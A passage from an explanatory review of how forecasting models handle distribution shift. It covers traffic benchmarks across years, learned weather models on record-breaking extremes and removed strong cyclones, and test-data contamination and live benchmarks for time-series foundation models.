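| AGCRN | 4.89 | 7.01 | 7.84 | 6.97 |

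Errors peaked in 2021 and fell in 2022, so they did not simply grow with the age of the training data. This pattern would fit a city returning to something like its old routine.

The LSTM did better in May 2020 than in 2019, probably because speeds vary less on emptier roads. Comparing the other models' errors in 2020 with those in 2019 therefore understates how much the shift hurt their accuracy. Graph WaveNet's error was 8% lower than the LSTM's on the same data in 2019, but 51% higher in 2020, 22% higher in 2021 and 8% higher in 2022. Most of its disadvantage had gone by 2022, three years after training, so the pandemic seems to have caused much of the loss of accuracy in New York, rather than ordinary change in the city.

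The pandemic is a useful test of an abrupt and extreme shift, but it makes ST-OOD a poor guide to how models perform in a normal year. Three of the six datasets (311 requests, pedestrians and New York speed) compare 2019 with 2020. Bike hires may be a fourth, since Wang and colleagues give the years as 2019 and 2020 in one place and 2013 and 2014 in another. The pandemic's effects also differed between datasets. In Zurich, the daily rhythm of pedestrian counts stayed fairly stable while the relations between places changed, and the reverse was true for 311 requests.

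In ST-OOD, only the datasets for taxi pickups (2013 to 2014) and California traffic flow (2016 to 2017) clearly predate the pandemic, and they show the two largest mean degradations. A year of ordinary change can apparently make forecasts much worse. However, the flow result, unlike the taxi result, depends on sensors being matched correctly, so the best evidence in ST-OOD about ordinary years comes from taxi pickups in one city.

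### Did methods designed for shift do better?

ST-OOD includes three methods that try to learn relations that stay the same when conditions change. The best of them, STONE, had a higher MAE than STID on all six datasets in the training year but a lower MAE on four of them a year later. On California flow, STONE's error went from 17.84 to 17.85, while STID's more than doubled. Wang and colleagues report that STID did better on most tasks, which is true only when counting both years. The plain MLP had a lower error than STONE in the later year on four of the six datasets, including bike hires (1.92 for the MLP, 3.06 for STONE).

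In the second study, the team proposed its own method, which divides the day into periods with different relations between sensors, learns a graph for each period, and blends the graphs to suit new data. On PEMS04 data from a year later, this lowered Graph WaveNet's error from 33.2 to 26.0, still above the LSTM's 24.3. The LSTM also had the lowest error in New York in all three later years. The largest gain that Wang and colleagues claim, 57% for STAEformer on PEMS07, is based on an RMSE of 23.29, but they report an MAE of 24.16. An RMSE cannot be smaller than the MAE of the same forecasts, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

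An earlier study, *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), also found little benefit from special training when forecasting electricity demand. It assembled ten time-series datasets with built-in shifts. Most involve classification, such as recognising sleep stages from brain recordings, and only one, AusElec, involves forecasting. AusElec divides Australian electricity consumption into 13 groups, made up of months and holidays, and tests whether models forecast well in all of them. Holidays are the main difficulty because a year has so few.

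Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can neglect rare groups at little cost. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

| Training method | What it adds | RMSE, chosen by average group | RMSE, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 397 ± 9 | 404 ± 7 |
| IB-ERM | Penalty that favours simpler internal representations | 394 ± 2 | 391 ± 5 |
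| GroupDRO | More weight on the groups with the largest errors | 409 ± 2 | 424 ± 13 |
| VREx | Penalty for unequal errors between groups | 415 ± 10 | 409 ± 4 |

The last two columns differ in whether the team chose training settings by average validation error across the groups or by error in the worst group. The best method improved on ordinary training by 1% or 3%, which is small relative to the uncertainty, and most of the others did worse than ordinary training. A larger improvement was possible, since the team puts the in-distribution RMSE at 232. Every month and the holidays appear in the training data, so AusElec tests rare conditions, not unseen ones. It also doesn't show how these methods would do in a later year.

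### A dataset with five years of sensors

Older traffic datasets cover less than six months, so they can't be used for tests across years. LargeST has readings every five minutes from 8,600 California sensors for 2017 to 2021, about 4.5 billion values. Liu and colleagues started with nearly 19,000 sensors, kept those on main carriageways, and left out any that lacked coordinates or were very far from the rest. They also provide smaller sets for Greater Los Angeles (3,834 sensors), the San Francisco Bay Area (2,352) and San Diego (716).

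Each sensor has nine items of metadata, including its coordinates, county, highway, direction of travel and number of lanes. Researchers can use these to hold out a county or a type of road, and to check that a sensor is the same one in two different years. Gaps in the readings are left unfilled, so each user must decide how to fill them, and different choices may lead to different forecast errors.

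Liu and colleagues suggest using 2020 and 2021 to test abrupt shift, but their own experiments use only 2019 data, split chronologically. Those experiments show how much graphs help when conditions stay similar. In San Diego, Graph WaveNet's MAE was 17.7, a third lower than the LSTM's 26.4. A road authority that avoided graph models to guard against shift would lose that advantage in ordinary weeks.

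Other researchers have since used LargeST to test frozen models between weekdays and weekends and between peak and off-peak hours. Its five years of data would also allow a cleaner version of ST-OOD. Training on 2017 and testing on 2018, then training on 2018 and testing on 2019, would give two estimates of ordinary yearly change. Training on 2019 and testing on 2020 would include the effects of the pandemic. All the data come from one state's highways, so tests on other cities would still be needed.

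### Scoring the new sensors separately

All these tests keep the set of sensors fixed. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, let it change. Their benchmark has a separate list of sensors for each year in nine California districts, with records from as early as 1999 up to 2025 and the same identity number for a sensor throughout. A sensor is new if it is on this year's list $\mathcal V_y$ but not on last year's:

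$$\Delta\mathcal V_y=\mathcal V_y\setminus\mathcal V_{y-1}.$$

This definition includes sensors that disappeared for a while and came back, so the benchmark also marks those that appear for the first time.

New sensors need their own score because they are too few to change the overall average much. *More Sensors Only One Field* (2026) uses another California dataset, PEMS-Stream, in which 12 sensors joined 822 existing ones in 2015. If a model's error on those 12 were twice its error elsewhere, the average over all sensors would rise by only 1.4%. The paper therefore reports errors for existing and new sensors separately, including zero-shot errors on new sensors, where the model has not been trained on their data. With only 12 new sensors, however, one unusual road can change their average error a lot.

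Yin and colleagues set an easier task, since each year's training data include the new sensors. They use the first 31 days on record in each year, split chronologically. They also rebuilt the data for these windows because the stored version filled some gaps with later readings, which put future information into the model's input.

Yin and colleagues compared 13 methods in two districts and seven of those methods in the other seven districts, and no method performed best in every district. Among the seven methods tested in all nine districts, Online-AN, which keeps training the previous year's model on all current sensors, had the lowest average error over all sensors in eight. Online-NN, which keeps training on the new sensors alone, had a higher error than Online-AN over all sensors in every district but the lowest error on new sensors in six. They ran each method only three or five times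 per district and note that the variation between runs does not establish statistical significance.

These results do not settle whether ST-OOD's early findings hold. ST-OOD freezes a model for a year, while Yin and colleagues let every method learn from the current year, so a graph model can correct outdated links. They found that adding new sensors to the training data changed the error on long-standing sensors by less than 1% in the two districts where they tested this. An authority that retrains every year can apparently add sensors without harming its forecasts for the old ones. Researchers could now use the benchmark's persistent identity numbers to repeat the frozen test and measure how much of the California result came from actual changes in traffic.

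## Can learned weather models forecast events beyond their training record?

Weather is much better suited than traffic to testing whether a model can forecast conditions absent from its training data. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis that combines past observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the global atmosphere. The training data usually start in 1979, so researchers can look up the hottest July temperature in that record for any place and check whether a later heatwave exceeded it. They can also delete every strong storm from the training data and retrain the model. Physics-based forecasts provide a comparison because their equations stay the same when the temperature passes a record.

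The models in this section forecast the atmosphere themselves, whereas those in the Shifts weather task mainly correct existing forecasts. FourCastNet, an early example, uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. *FourCastNet* (2022) calls for more rigorous studies before anyone treats deep learning as a mature way to forecast hurricanes.

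### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones. A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. The team made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

| Training set | What the team removed |
|---|---|
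| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, but no strong cyclones |
| None in the western Pacific | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in that part of the tropics |
| None in the North Atlantic | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in that part of the tropics |

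The 988 hPa limit roughly separates Category 3 to 5 cyclones from weaker ones. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each of the five training sets. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these cyclones Category 5. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states per cyclone, which gave 5,100 forecasts for each training set.

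The networks trained on the full or randomly reduced data predicted the fall in pressure fairly well, though they made the cyclones somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hPa, so they typically missed the peak intensity by about 10 hPa or more. When the forecast started a day after the cyclone had passed 988 hPa, they predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 of these networks' forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, which would have suggested a moderate Category 3 storm.

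The random removal shows that having less data did not cause the failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted those cyclones' tracks about as well as the networks trained on all the data, probably because tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical balance between the pressure difference across a cyclone and the forces on the circling air. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. Networks trained on strong cyclones could therefore predict them without satisfying the balance, so enforcing it might not help a network trained without them.

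### Strong cyclones missing from one ocean

The networks did much better when the team removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. They predicted that every tested cyclone there would intensify, and many forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on the full dataset on three of 13 cyclones and did worse on the rest.

Interpolation means predicting a case that lies among the training examples, and extrapolation means predicting one that lies beyond them. A Category 5 cyclone in the Atlantic can be stronger than any Atlantic cyclone in the training data but still resemble Pacific cyclones in that data. The contrast suggests that FourCastNet can apply what it learned in one ocean to another, but can't extrapolate from Category 1 and 2 cyclones to Category 5.

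All the networks were trained on some low-pressure storms, since even the data without strong tropical cyclones included many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour, and the two types also differ in how wind relates to pressure. A test that only checks whether one variable is outside its training range can therefore misjudge how much an event differs from the training data.

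The Atlantic test was also fairly mild, because only about 9% of the samples removed in the global experiment came from the North Atlantic, compared with 51% from the western Pacific. In a press release on Smart Cities Dive (2026), Hassanzadeh says the team reached the same conclusion about Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was unprecedented there but not in other regions.

Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way. But this experiment tested only one model and one kind of extreme.

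### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested more models without retraining them. They had released the study in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each grid cell $s$ and calendar month $m$, they defined the heat record as

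$$r_{s,m}=\max_{t\in m,\ 1979\text{–}2017}x_{s,t},$$

where $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature two metres above the ground. They defined wind records in the same way and cold records with the minimum. In 2020, the land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce many of these, since it covers many cells and lasts for days.

The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Averaged over all weather, the learned models mostly had lower errors than HRES. On the record-breaking events, HRES had lower errors at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage in the first few days.

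For forecasts two days ahead, the learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold records. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and HRES only mildly underestimated the largest heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme training value. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, co-author Erich Fischer calls the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

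Forecasting a local record is a weaker test of extrapolation than forecasting a cyclone unlike any in the training data, because a global model may have trained on similar values from elsewhere. For example, 40 °C may be new to London but not to southern Spain. The GraphCast version used for 2020 had also trained on data up to 2019, so some of the "records" may already have been broken in its training data.

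### Does the growing error prove a limit?

GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimise squared error, so they learn to predict the average of all the ways the weather might develop. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of this average would have larger errors the further an event exceeded the training record.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let $y$ be how far the temperature ends up from normal, and let $x$ be the best possible forecast of its average. If $x$ and the remaining error are independent and normally distributed, and $x$ explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in $y$, then

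$$E[x-y\mid y]=-(1-R^2)\,y.$$

With $R^2=0.9$, the forecast averages 9 °C above normal for days that turn out 10 °C above normal, and 13.5 °C above normal for days that turn out 15 °C above normal. The shortfall grows linearly from 1 to 1.5 °C, even though the forecast has no upper limit. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it does not smooth out extremes in this way.

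Scoring only the observed records favours a model that predicts too many of them, so Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms, and HRES still did better. However, they scored HRES against ECMWF's own analysis and the main versions of the learned models against ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the two-day-ahead forecasts for 2020 using both references. For temperature records, all three learned models had lower errors than HRES when errors were measured against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors when they were measured against ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, HRES had lower errors with either reference, so the evidence of a weakness in the learned models is stronger for wind than for temperature.

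Zhang then worked on a second comparison that helps explain the disagreement. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES and three learned models on data from 2022, with ECMWF's analysis as the reference for all of them. These are the results for heat records, combined over lead times of one to ten days:

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted per record observed |
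|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly forecasts more records but also raises more false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally did best. At longer lead times, it did worst of the models on a score that includes false alarms, but that score penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. Once the team corrected for how often each model predicts extremes, the forecasts were similarly informative, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier comparison, also found no significant drawback to learned models on extremes.

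For a heat-warning service that fears missed events more than false alarms, HRES may still be the better single forecast.

### Ensembles that narrow the gap

Newer learned models produce an ensemble of possible forecasts, so they don't have to average out the extremes. Academic groups, rather than the companies that built the models, have used these ensembles to respond to the claim that learned models fail on record-breaking events.

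*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The comparison uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

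But a simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, which means many of its misses came from errors that are easy to correct. Its Brier score was still worse than those of the learned models.

These results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analysis, but the learned models' advantage became inconsistent with ERA5 as the reference. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 still had a better Brier score for record-breaking events, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

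The team defined records from the years 1979 to 2017, whereas WeatherNext 2's training data run to 2021 according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, so some of the records may not have been beyond its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues used all the years from 1979 to 2021 and then raised the threshold further:

$$u(k)=r+k\,s.$$

Here $r$ is the local record and $s$ is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest values. At each threshold $u(k)$, they calculated the CRPS from the part of the forecast above the threshold, including cases where no record occurred. They compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's, using ERA5 as the reference.

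For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record ($k=0$) and 55% to 62% better at $k=2$. This seems to be evidence against a cap, though it is limited because only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded the $k=2$ threshold, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted about eight times as many of these extremes as occurred. Part of that excess may come from a difference between ECMWF's model and ERA5, the dataset used to set the thresholds.

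The results for cold are more convincing. In the 203 cases at $k=2$, WeatherNext 2's average error beyond the threshold was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (0.38 against 0.74 K). For wind, three of the four learned ensembles were better than the physics-based ensemble when the threshold was the old record, but two of them lost this advantage at higher thresholds and longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse throughout.

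In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in the first several days, while the ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analysis. ERA5, which the learned models were trained on, also underestimates cyclone winds, so their error may come from the training data rather than a limit on extrapolation.

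None of these ensemble tests removes the strongest events from training. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they suggest studying those limits with removal experiments. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes one such test on StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. After training without the longest and most intense storms, StormGen still produced storms in the excluded range. This does not contradict the FourCastNet result, because StormGen does not have to predict when or where a real storm will occur.

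Simulated extreme events could also add to a forecasting model's training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model simulated it turning towards the American coast, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa below that of Hurricane Sandy.

### Starting from a colder or warmer climate

Climate change shifts ordinary weather as well as the extremes. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model. Most of the team worked at ECMWF. They started a ten-day forecast on every day of three years: 1955, as a stand-in for the pre-industrial climate; 2023; and a simulated 2049 that is 2.9 K warmer than pre-industrial times. The table gives the average drift in global temperature, in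 kelvin per day:

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.03 | about 0 | −0.04 |
| GraphCast | +0.03 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

AIFS drifted towards the climate of its training data, warming in colder climates and cooling in warmer ones. Pangu-Weather cooled in every climate, but it cooled by an extra 0.04 K per day in 2049, about the same as AIFS. GraphCast cooled the land and warmed the tropical oceans, and these errors cancel out in its average. Over land, all three models cooled most where the future climate differed most from the present one.

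Despite this drift, typical errors in 2049 were about as large as in 2023. This may be because the starting state already contains the extra warmth, and because 1.5 K of warming since 2023 is small compared with ordinary changes in the weather. Drifts of 0.4 to 0.7 K over ten days are a bigger problem for climate studies that would run such a model for years.

The 2049 results also depend on a simulation from a version of ECMWF's physics-based model. AIFS and GraphCast were both trained partly on data from that family of models, which may have made the simulated future easier for them to forecast.

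### Why average scores miss the problem

*WeatherBench 2* (2023) provides common data, code and a public website for comparing global forecasts 1 to 14 days ahead. Its headline scores are averages of overall performance, so a failure on rare events barely changes them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, heat records made up about 0.09% of all combinations of land cell and time in 2020. If a model's squared error were ten times as large on those records as elsewhere, its overall root-mean-square error would be only about 0.4% higher than if its squared error were the same everywhere.

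In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet's average scores for the globe and for the tropics were similar with and without strong cyclones in the training data. A leaderboard based on those scores would have ranked the networks about equally, although the ones trained without strong cyclones could not predict a Category 5 cyclone.

Averaging scores over a smaller area helps only partly. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and another learned model, FourCastNet 3, had almost the same CRPS globally, but GenCast's was clearly better around cyclones. Yet GenCast underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did during the first six days, so even the local average did not reveal the error that matters most for damage.

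WeatherBench 2 is still useful for finding these failures because it also stores the forecasts. Zhang et al., Wessel et al. and Van Velthoven et al. each took forecasts from its archive and rescored them on record-breaking weather.

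## Do foundation models generalise, or have they seen the test data?

Researchers could check whether a heatwave exceeded a weather model's training record because most of these models learn from one public archive, ERA5. Time-series foundation models learn from a much wider mix of data, including electricity use, web traffic, road sensor readings and sales, and their developers do not always publish a full list of the datasets.

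To train a foundation model for forecasting, developers give a network a stretch of a series and have it forecast the values that follow, which are hidden from it. They adjust the network to reduce the error and repeat this over the whole collection of series. TimesFM processes a series in patches of consecutive values, while the first version of Chronos converts each value to one of a fixed set of tokens, much as a language model handles words. The trained model can forecast a new series zero-shot, from its recent values alone.

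A low zero-shot error on a public dataset can have several explanations. The model may have learned patterns, such as daily cycles, that carry over to new series. It may instead have trained on the test series, in which case the test is in-distribution. Or the series may be so regular that almost any model would forecast it well.

### One model's test set is another's training data

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the datasets used with 22 models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets it found, only 6%, or about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models.

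The other 94% can still be fair tests of particular models, but they make it hard to compare models with each other. For example, the Australian Electricity Demand dataset was pretraining data for Lag-Llama and Timer but a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. If Lag-Llama beat Chronos on it, we couldn't tell whether Lag-Llama was the better forecaster or had an advantage from training on the data.

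Dataset names are a poor guide to overlap. One widely used electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. The "Elecdemand" dataset is part of the Australian data with its values divided by 1,000. Chronos's pretraining data include solar power for every American state, and the GIFT-Eval benchmark tests models on Alabama's solar power only, averaged over different intervals. A search for identical files would miss the Elecdemand and solar overlaps. The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the solar overlap and left that data out of training as a precaution.

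### Leakage from other series in the same period

A model can also benefit from test-period information without having trained on the test series. If its training data include the German stock index during the crash of early 2020, they contain information about how the American index moved in the same weeks. Meyer and colleagues call this indirect leakage, to distinguish it from direct leakage, where the training data include the test series itself.

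Rodrigo and Ortiz ran an experiment on public transport in Madrid. They tested a model on metro ridership, which it had never trained on. Its mean absolute error was 439 when the bus, road and train series in its training data stopped before the test period, and 248 (43% lower) when those series continued through it. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, so this is close to the worst case for this kind of leakage.

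Meyer and colleagues then tested a more diluted overlap between the training and test periods. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500 in 2020. For one model the seven indices ended in December 2019, and for the other they ran through 2020, which added less than 1% to the training data. Up to 1 May, the model trained on the 2020 data had an average error of about 190 points, compared with 217 for the other, and did better in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the period their errors were almost equal (108.3 and 108.7).

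The timing of the gain fits leakage, but the longer series also gave the model an example of a sudden crash, which might have helped it forecast a crash in any year. Training a third version on an earlier crash, with no data from 2020, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Meyer and colleagues admit that the size of both effects is mostly unknown. They cite isolated cases where direct leakage improved test scores by more than 50%, and nobody has measured indirect leakage in a full-scale foundation model. It is therefore unclear how much of these models' published accuracy would disappear on clean data.

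They propose two requirements for a fair test. The first is that developers may train on anything they like, so the benchmark's designers have to find test data that no model could have trained on. The second is that every test observation must be later than the training data of every model in the comparison:

$$t_{\text{test}}>\max_m t_m,$$

where $t_m$ is the last date in model $m$'s training data. A newly discovered series from 2020 would meet the first requirement but not the second. Adding one recent model to a comparison also moves the earliest permitted test date for all the others.

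### Does contamination leave traces in a model?

When developers do not disclose their training data, an auditor can only examine how the model behaves. Low error alone proves little, since a smooth seasonal series is easy for any model. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, therefore fine-tune the model briefly on the suspect dataset. Their idea is that a model that has already trained on the data should improve quickly while its weights hardly change. They measure this as

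$$a_t=\frac{(\ell_0-\ell_t)/\ell_0}{w_t},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the error after $t$ rounds of fine-tuning and $w_t$ is how far the weights have moved. If the error falls by 20% in two models but the weights of the first move only half as far, the first has twice the score.

A clean model can also improve quickly on an easy dataset. To correct for this, Li and colleagues run the same procedure on four reference methods that were not pretrained on time series, including one pretrained on photographs. They then use a simple classifier to compare the suspect model with the references. They set the classifier's threshold so that it flags none of the known clean datasets in a validation set.

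They tested six foundation models on 137 datasets, using the developers' documentation to decide which datasets were contaminated. The best version of the audit had a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of contaminated and clean datasets that are classified correctly, so guessing would score 0.50. Using the model's initial error alone scored 0.53. The audit is better than the alternatives but a weak detector, though any errors in the documentation would add to its apparent mistakes.

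Li and colleagues also applied the audit to the 50 datasets of the TIME benchmark, and it classified 97.3% of the 300 model-dataset pairs as clean. They take this as support for the claim that TIME is free of leakage. But they had assumed that TIME was clean, so the figure measures how often the audit classifies clean data correctly. If it does so for 97% of clean datasets and has a balanced accuracy of 0.60, it detects about 23% of contaminated ones. It would then have classified about 77% of the pairs as clean even if all of them had been contaminated.

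### Test data that no model has used

Benchmark designers can try to meet the first requirement by collecting data that model developers have not used. GIFT-Eval has 23 test datasets containing 177 million values, and a separate pretraining collection of about 230 billion values. Developers who train only on that collection should avoid direct overlap, but many add other data. The benchmark fev-bench has 96 datasets and also uses fixed historical data.

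Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) evaluated 12 foundation models on TIME, a benchmark with 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks. They argue that most recent benchmarks recombine datasets that have been public for years, which makes contamination more likely and limits the variety of the tests. They collected their data from government portals, companies, universities, open repositories and competitions, and chose datasets that earlier forecasting benchmarks had never or rarely used.

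Using datasets that are new to benchmarks, as TIME does, only partly protects against leakage. A new series may have been on a government website for years, where a model developer could have found it. It can also cover the same months as related series in the training data, which can leak information about the test period indirectly. Now that TIME is published, its data can also end up in the training data of later models.

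Having few clean datasets is also a problem because the choice of datasets can determine which model ranks first. Meyer and colleagues cite an analysis by Roque and colleagues in which 46% of the models tested could be made to look best by picking four suitable datasets.

The TIME team looked for series that resemble random noise, and replaced values very far from their neighbours with the preceding value. They set the limit wide enough to keep real spikes, but they may still have replaced some sudden changes that matter for studying shift, along with the recording errors. Average scores can hide failures on the spikes that remain. In one example from Qiao and colleagues, TimesFM 2.5 had a good MASE of 0.66 although its forecast missed the spikes that were the series' main feature.

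### Test data from after the models' release

A time cutoff meets the second requirement, since a model cannot have trained on hours that came after its release, but it leaves very little data for testing new models. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) ran the same comparison on old and new data to measure how much the cutoff matters. He fixed the analysis in advance and published proof of the date.

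The task was to forecast the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity in nine Norwegian and Swedish market zones, hour by hour for four days. The foundation models were Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026 without disclosing its training data. The baselines were a standard seasonal statistical model (SARIMA) and a model built from decision trees.

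| | 2025 data | Data after 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily forecasts per zone | 361 | 14 |
| Foundation models' lead, in percentage points of error | 0.95 to 1.35 | 0.73 to 1.33 |
| Smallest lead the test could reliably detect | 0.41 | 2.99 |
| Result | Clear lead | Not determined |

The leads are similar in both periods, so there is no sign that contamination produced the lead in 2025. But the new data can't rule it out, because they consist of only 14 overlapping forecasts covering 17 days. Based on the two detection limits in the table, a reliable test for a lead of one point would need between 60 and 125 daily forecasts, or two to four months of data. The foundation models' predicted distributions had a clearly lower CRPS than SARIMA's on the new data, although Nicolaysen notes that how he constructed SARIMA's distributions may explain part of the difference.

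### A live round in Impermanent

A live benchmark collects forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) does this with activity on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. It follows the 400 repositories with the most stars, which users give to projects they like, and counts new stars, code uploads, reported issues and proposed changes for each. That makes 1,600 series, which the models forecast by the hour, day, week and month.

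In the daily round of 4 January 2026, for example, each model received up to 512 days of counts for a series and forecast the next seven days. For each day it gave nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. After the seven days, the benchmark scored the forecasts with MASE and CRPS. The next round started on 11 January, so the forecast periods follow one another without overlap. The benchmark leaves out the latest round in case some counts are still incomplete.

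Garza and colleagues divide each score by that of a rule that always predicts zero, which makes scores comparable across groups of series. A value below 1 means the model did better than this rule. They compared eleven models, and by 12 February 2026 the four pretrained ones held the top four places. The table shows these four and two of the simpler methods.

| Model | Median MASE relative to zero rule | Median CRPS relative to zero rule | Mean rank, MASE | Mean rank, CRPS |
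|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 2.98 | 2.04 |
| TiRex | 0.76 | 2.27 | 2.94 | 4.22 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 3.03 | 4.17 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.79 | 2.34 | 3.34 | 4.35 |
| Dynamic Optimised Theta (statistical) | 1.52 | 2.49 | 5.84 | 6.09 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.27 | 2.95 | 5.39 | 9.50 |

The pretrained models' lead over the statistical methods is good evidence that their accuracy does not come only from remembered test data. But none of the eleven models beat always predicting zero on median CRPS. That prediction is exactly right in any hour when nobody reports an issue, while a model that assigns some probability to an issue gets a worse score.

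The snapshot also covers a short period. Hourly scoring began on 8 February, four days before the snapshot, and the daily and weekly rounds had run for less than six weeks. The first monthly round started on 1 October 2025, but Chronos-2 became public later that month, so its forecast for that round was probably made after the start date. Garza and colleagues expect the rankings to change as more rounds accumulate.

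### Did live testing change the ranking?

GitHub activity is only one kind of data. TS-Arena, another live benchmark from 2026, has three datasets from a single domain. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 17 datasets from 11 domains, including weather, river flow, bitcoin prices, earthquakes and Wikipedia page views. Seven of the datasets had occasional gaps, so the published results cover only the other ten, from 1 June to 1 July 2026.

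Wen and colleagues compared the CRPS ranking of eight foundation models on live data with their rankings on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. On all three benchmarks, Chronos-2 came first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, while Chronos-Bolt and Sundial were near the bottom. On the live data, the order was almost reversed. They conclude that a high score on a static benchmark may not carry over to real use, and attribute the change in ranking mainly to differences in how well the models handle drift.

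The detailed results give reason to doubt this. The table shows each model's average rank among the eight foundation models and four classical methods, and its errors on hourly bitcoin prices.

| Model | Average rank, RMSE | Average rank, CRPS | Bitcoin, mean percentage error | Bitcoin, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 | 1.0% | 0.136 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 | 1.0% | 0.112 |
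| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 | 1.0% | 0.118 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.80 | 4.70 | 1.0% | 0.010 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 | 2.0% | 0.018 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 3.90 | 1.1% | 0.010 |
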